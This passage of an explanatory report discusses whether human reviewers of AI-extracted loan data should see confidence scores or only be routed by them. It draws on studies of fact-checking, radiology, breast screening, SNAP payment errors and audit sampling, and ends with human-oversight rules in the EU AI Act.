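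In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each and always saw the AI's probability. The researchers measured how often people were right at each probability level, then used the results to predict how accurate different policies would be, including ones they had not yet tried.

| Who decides | Do people see the AI's probability? | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|---:|
| People decide everything | No | 67.3% |
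| People decide everything | Yes | 73.5% |
| The AI decides everything | – | 73.3% |
| The AI decides when it is confident, people decide the rest | No | 74.8% |
| The AI decides when it is confident, people decide the rest | Yes | 75.1% |

In a second experiment, people decided either every case or only the cases the AI was not confident about, with or without seeing the AI's probabilities. All the results were within 1.6 points of the predictions. Showing the probabilities was clearly helpful when people decided every case, but made no detectable difference when the AI took the cases it was confident about.

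Routing has already used most of the information in the score. The AI's probabilities for the statements passed to people were all between about one third and two thirds, so showing them added little information. People who didn't see the individual probabilities still learned that 57% of these statements were true. Similarly, a lender could tell reviewers that one in five values in their queue is wrong. If nearly all the values in the queue score around 0.8, showing each score would add almost nothing.

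When the AI was confident, people would have done better to follow it than to use their own judgement. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this mainly to people's overconfidence. True statements made up 29% of those people called definitely false. People also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when it was completely unsure. This is direct evidence that a high score makes people check less, though the researchers estimate that the reduced effort had only a small effect on the quality of people's own information.

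The lender has less reason to distrust its reviewers, who have the document in front of them. Checking the unflagged fields would find about 131 of the 160 errors. It would make the records worse only if reviewers also introduced errors into more than 131 of the 18,640 correct values, or 0.7%. That is unlikely if they only confirm or correct what is on the screen, but quite possible if they retype every field. The cost of checking, rather than the risk of new errors, is therefore the lender's reason to accept most unflagged values unseen.

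Sending statements to people also improves accuracy less as models improve. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o, the best policy would still send some statements to people but would be hardly more accurate than letting the AI decide everything.

### Radiologists with AI predictions

*Against human-AI collaboration* (2023), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quotes the abstract of a working paper by Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz on radiologists who received AI predictions. The radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight compared with their own, and treated the two as independent evidence although both came partly from the same image. The working paper concludes that, unless training can correct these mistakes, most cases should go either to a radiologist or to the AI, and rarely to a radiologist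 with AI assistance. According to *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), the predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance on average.

Loan reviewers could make the same mistake by treating the software's score and their own reading as independent evidence. A reviewer who sees a score of 0.97 and then reads a smudged digit the same way as the software may feel doubly sure.

People also change how they respond to AI over time. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. Across more than 100,000 scans, radiologists agreed with 84% of its positive findings and 97% of its negative ones. They rejected 30% of the positive findings at first, but only 12% by the second year. The number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled,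 and patient mortality did not change.

The falling rejection rate could mean that radiologists had learned when the AI was right, or that they had stopped questioning it. Agreement rates can't show which, and mortality is too coarse a measure to reveal a small rise in missed clots. A lender whose reviewers correct fewer and fewer values would have the same problem unless it planted errors to see whether reviewers caught them.

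MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial of about 106,000 women, both routed on scores and showed them. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. In the other group, an AI score determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram, and they could also see the score and the AI's marks on suspicious areas. The AI group needed 44% fewer readings. In the final results, published in *The Lancet* in early 2026, screening found 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were no more common with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76 without it.

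This is strong evidence that combining routing and display can work in practice, but it can't show how much each contributed. The trial also differs from the lender's routing in that at least one radiologist still read every mammogram.

A bank that has two people check every field could copy this design by giving unflagged fields one check and flagged fields two. It would make 21,200 checks instead of 40,000, or 47% fewer. If the second reviewer finds errors at the same rate as the first and independently of them, the bank would miss about 38 errors instead of 14. The MASAI group with AI found more cancers than the control group despite fewer readings, so the AI's information must have more than made up for the lost second readings in that trial.

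### When there are too few reviewers

Most lenders can't check everything, so they also need scores to ration their reviewers' time. Lonkar treats this as an optimisation problem. The lender chooses the threshold that minimises the expected cost of errors and reviews, while keeping the queue within its reviewers' capacity and the error rate in each critical field below a fixed limit.

Sometimes no threshold meets both conditions. For example, if the lender can tolerate an error rate of 0.25% in unflagged incomes and the actual rate is 0.85%, it needs a longer queue or a better score. Under Lonkar's rule, the lender must not then accept values automatically, and must not relax the limit after seeing the test results. A lender with a fixed number of reviewers may be tempted to set the threshold by the length of the queue without checking how many errors it lets through.

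Sorting a queue only by score also puts some values in the wrong order. The table shows how much a perfect check of each kind of field would save on average, using the earlier costs of $200 for a wrong income and $5 for a wrong address line.

| Field | Chance of an error | Average saving from a check |
|---|---:|---:|
| Flagged income | 20% | $40.00 |
| Unflagged income | 0.85% | $1.70 |
| Flagged address line | 20% | $1.00 |
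| Unflagged address line | 0.85% | $0.04 |

If time is short, reviewers should check the unflagged incomes before the flagged address lines. A single threshold puts the address lines first, and a reviewer who sees them in yellow beside plain incomes will probably check them first too. With routing, the lender can correct the order without explaining it to anyone, by ranking the queue by expected saving instead of by score.

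Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, simulated a similar choice for the US programme that helps low-income households buy food. From October 2027, a state whose payment error rate is 6% or more will have to pay part of the cost of benefits. Staff can recheck cases before payment, but don't have time to recheck them all. The simulation used federal audit records to compare three ways of choosing what to check:

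- A statistical model ranks whole cases by risk, and reviewers search the riskiest ones for errors.
- An AI flags specific discrepancies, such as wages that don't match the pay stub, and reviewers check only those.
- Reviewers check all the flags first, starting with the riskiest cases, and then search the riskiest cases that have no flags.

Of the 27 states and districts that started at or above the 6% limit, ranking by risk brought 25 below it, flags alone brought 19, and combining the two brought 26. Where both ranking alone and the combination succeeded, ranking alone typically cost about seven times as much.

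The size of that saving depends on the assumptions. Chohlas-Wood assumed that a reviewer takes five minutes to check a flag, that 80% of flags are right and that the reviewer corrects 80% of the real errors flagged. Chohlas-Wood also assumed that an ordinary search of one part of a case takes ten minutes and succeeds half the time. An hour spent on flags would therefore correct 7.7 errors on average, while an hour of ordinary searching would correct three parts on average, even if every part contained an error. No state has yet shown that an AI can flag errors this reliably. The combination stayed cheaper in most places when Chohlas-Wood varied the assumptions.

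Knowing the limits of flags may be more useful to a lender than knowing the savings. The simulated AI can't detect income from a job the applicant never mentioned, because no document in the file contains it. In Massachusetts, reviewers who checked only flags ran out of flagged errors to correct while the state's error rate was still above 6%. Washington, D.C. needed to eliminate about 57% of its errors by value, but the combination eliminated only 55%. Like the lender's reviewers who stop after the last flag, reviewers there missed other errors in the files they opened, which partly explains the shortfall.

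A Portuguese programme has tried this kind of review on real documents. *Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (Marques, Duarte and colleagues, 2025) describes how the government checks about 80,000 claims for energy-saving home improvements. Each claim has an average of 11 documents and more than 80 items to verify. GPT-4o reads the documents, and the system compares the results with what the claimant entered. It labels matching items "No Verification Needed" and the rest "Manual Check".

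After reviewers began using the system, their productivity rose by about 20%, and the share of applicants who appealed fell from 25.8% to 20.4%. In a test on 200 claims, about 88% of the system's outputs were accurate, and it rarely missed a real discrepancy. Marques and colleagues estimate that reviewers could skip 76% of the item checks. That estimate includes items where the system made an obvious error, such as a misplaced digit, so it doesn't measure how many checks reviewers actually skipped.

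The labels fall between display and routing. Reviewers can still open any item, but most are labelled as not needing review. Nobody counted the errors that reviewers missed in those items, and a fall in appeals can't replace that count, because claimants have no reason to appeal against a mistake in their favour. The before-and-after comparison also has no control group. Several reviewers who joined after the launch lost confidence in the system when it made mistakes, mostly minor errors or false alerts, which are the kind that reviewers can see.

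### Auditing the unflagged fields

A lender that accepts unflagged values without a check can estimate how many are wrong by auditing a random sample. If it checks 1,000 of the 18,800 unflagged fields, it should expect to find about 8.5 errors. The audit costs $500, nearly as much as the whole review queue, and leaves more than 150 errors in the other fields.

Some products have this built in. Hyperscience lets a customer choose what share of fields to audit, and its help page gives 10% as an example. According to Hyperscience's *Scoring Transcription Accuracy*, the audit scores the software only on values above the confidence threshold, which would otherwise go unchecked. But *What is Quality Assurance?* says the audit takes place after the work is complete and doesn't change the output. A lender that wants to correct the errors the audit finds has to arrange that separately.

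A sample of 1,000 fields gives only a rough estimate. If the lender finds eight errors, the 95% interval for the true error rate runs from about 0.35% to 1.6%, or 65 to 295 errors across all the unflagged fields. The flags would catch 79% of all wrong values if there are 65 such errors, but only 45% if there are 295. At 45%, by the break-even rule from the dictation experiment, showing them would do more harm than good on a screen where reviewers check every field.

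If all 1,000 values are right, the rule of three (an upper limit of about 3/*n*) still allows a rate of 0.3%, or 56 errors. The exact limit for *n* fields at 95% confidence is

1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>.

Lonkar calculates that it takes 2,995 fields without an error to show that the rate is below 0.1%.

These formulas assume that errors are independent, but one unfamiliar payslip layout can produce the same mistake in hundreds of files, so sampling one field from each of 1,000 files gives much better evidence than sampling every field from 50 files. The lender should also sample important fields, such as income, more heavily, because a simple random sample of 1,000 fields would include only about 50 incomes, and most such samples would contain no wrong income.

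Auditors can also miss errors. If they detect 82% of them, the lender will find about seven errors instead of 8.5 and underestimate how many get through. Hyperscience's audits accept a value as correct when two entries for the field match, which guards against typing mistakes. This doesn't help if both entries give the year-to-date figure, so auditors need the lender's rules and the whole document. They should also work without seeing the software's values, because checking a visible value with a known high score repeats the review that the audit is supposed to test.

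### The case for showing and the case for hiding

The best argument for showing scores is that reviewers can't take responsibility for a decision without seeing all the evidence. A reviewer who knows that a certain employer prints its year-to-date column first can combine that knowledge with the score, which a fixed threshold can't do. In the fact-checking experiment, people who had to decide every case were about six points more accurate when they saw the AI's probabilities. Lonkar wants reviewers to see the confidence score along with the printed text, its place on the page, any conversion the software made and the results of consistency checks. The reviewer can then explain a decision if a customer later disputes it.

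Hidden thresholds also make it hard for reviewers to notice that something has gone wrong. If every account number gets a score of 0.99 after a software update, including the smudged ones, reviewers who see the scores may spot the problem, while those who see only a queue may take its shorter length as an improvement.

The argument for hiding scores is that a second check is useful only if it can fail independently of the first. Some wrong values get high scores from the software, and a reviewer who trusts high scores will be least careful with these errors, which the software can't detect. When the score is hidden, the reviewer has to look at the payslip to judge the value.

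Accountability requires a record of the score but not necessarily showing it to reviewers, so it is a weaker reason for display than it may seem. The lender can store every score, threshold and correction, show them to the supervisors who monitor the software, and reveal them to reviewers after they have decided. The record should also show which fields a person checked. Under routing, nobody looks at 94% of the lender's fields before they reach the approved file, and a single "reviewed by" line at the bottom would hide that.

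The law doesn't settle whether to show reviewers the scores or only route on them. Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which doesn't apply yet, will require high-risk AI systems to allow effective human oversight. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and override it. The Act treats systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk but exempts some that perform only a narrow procedural task, and its introductory text gives turning unstructured data into structured data as an example. Software that only copies figures from payslips may therefore fall outside Article 14, but software that also rates the borrower probably wouldn't. In 2011, US bank regulators issued model risk guidance asking banks to have competent, independent people challenge their models and to compare the models' outputs with real outcomes.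 They didn't ask for a person to check every output. They defined a model as a quantitative method that produces estimates, which fits a confidence score better than a copied pay date. Regulators have since revisited the guidance, so a bank needs to check the current text before deciding which of its extraction tools are covered.
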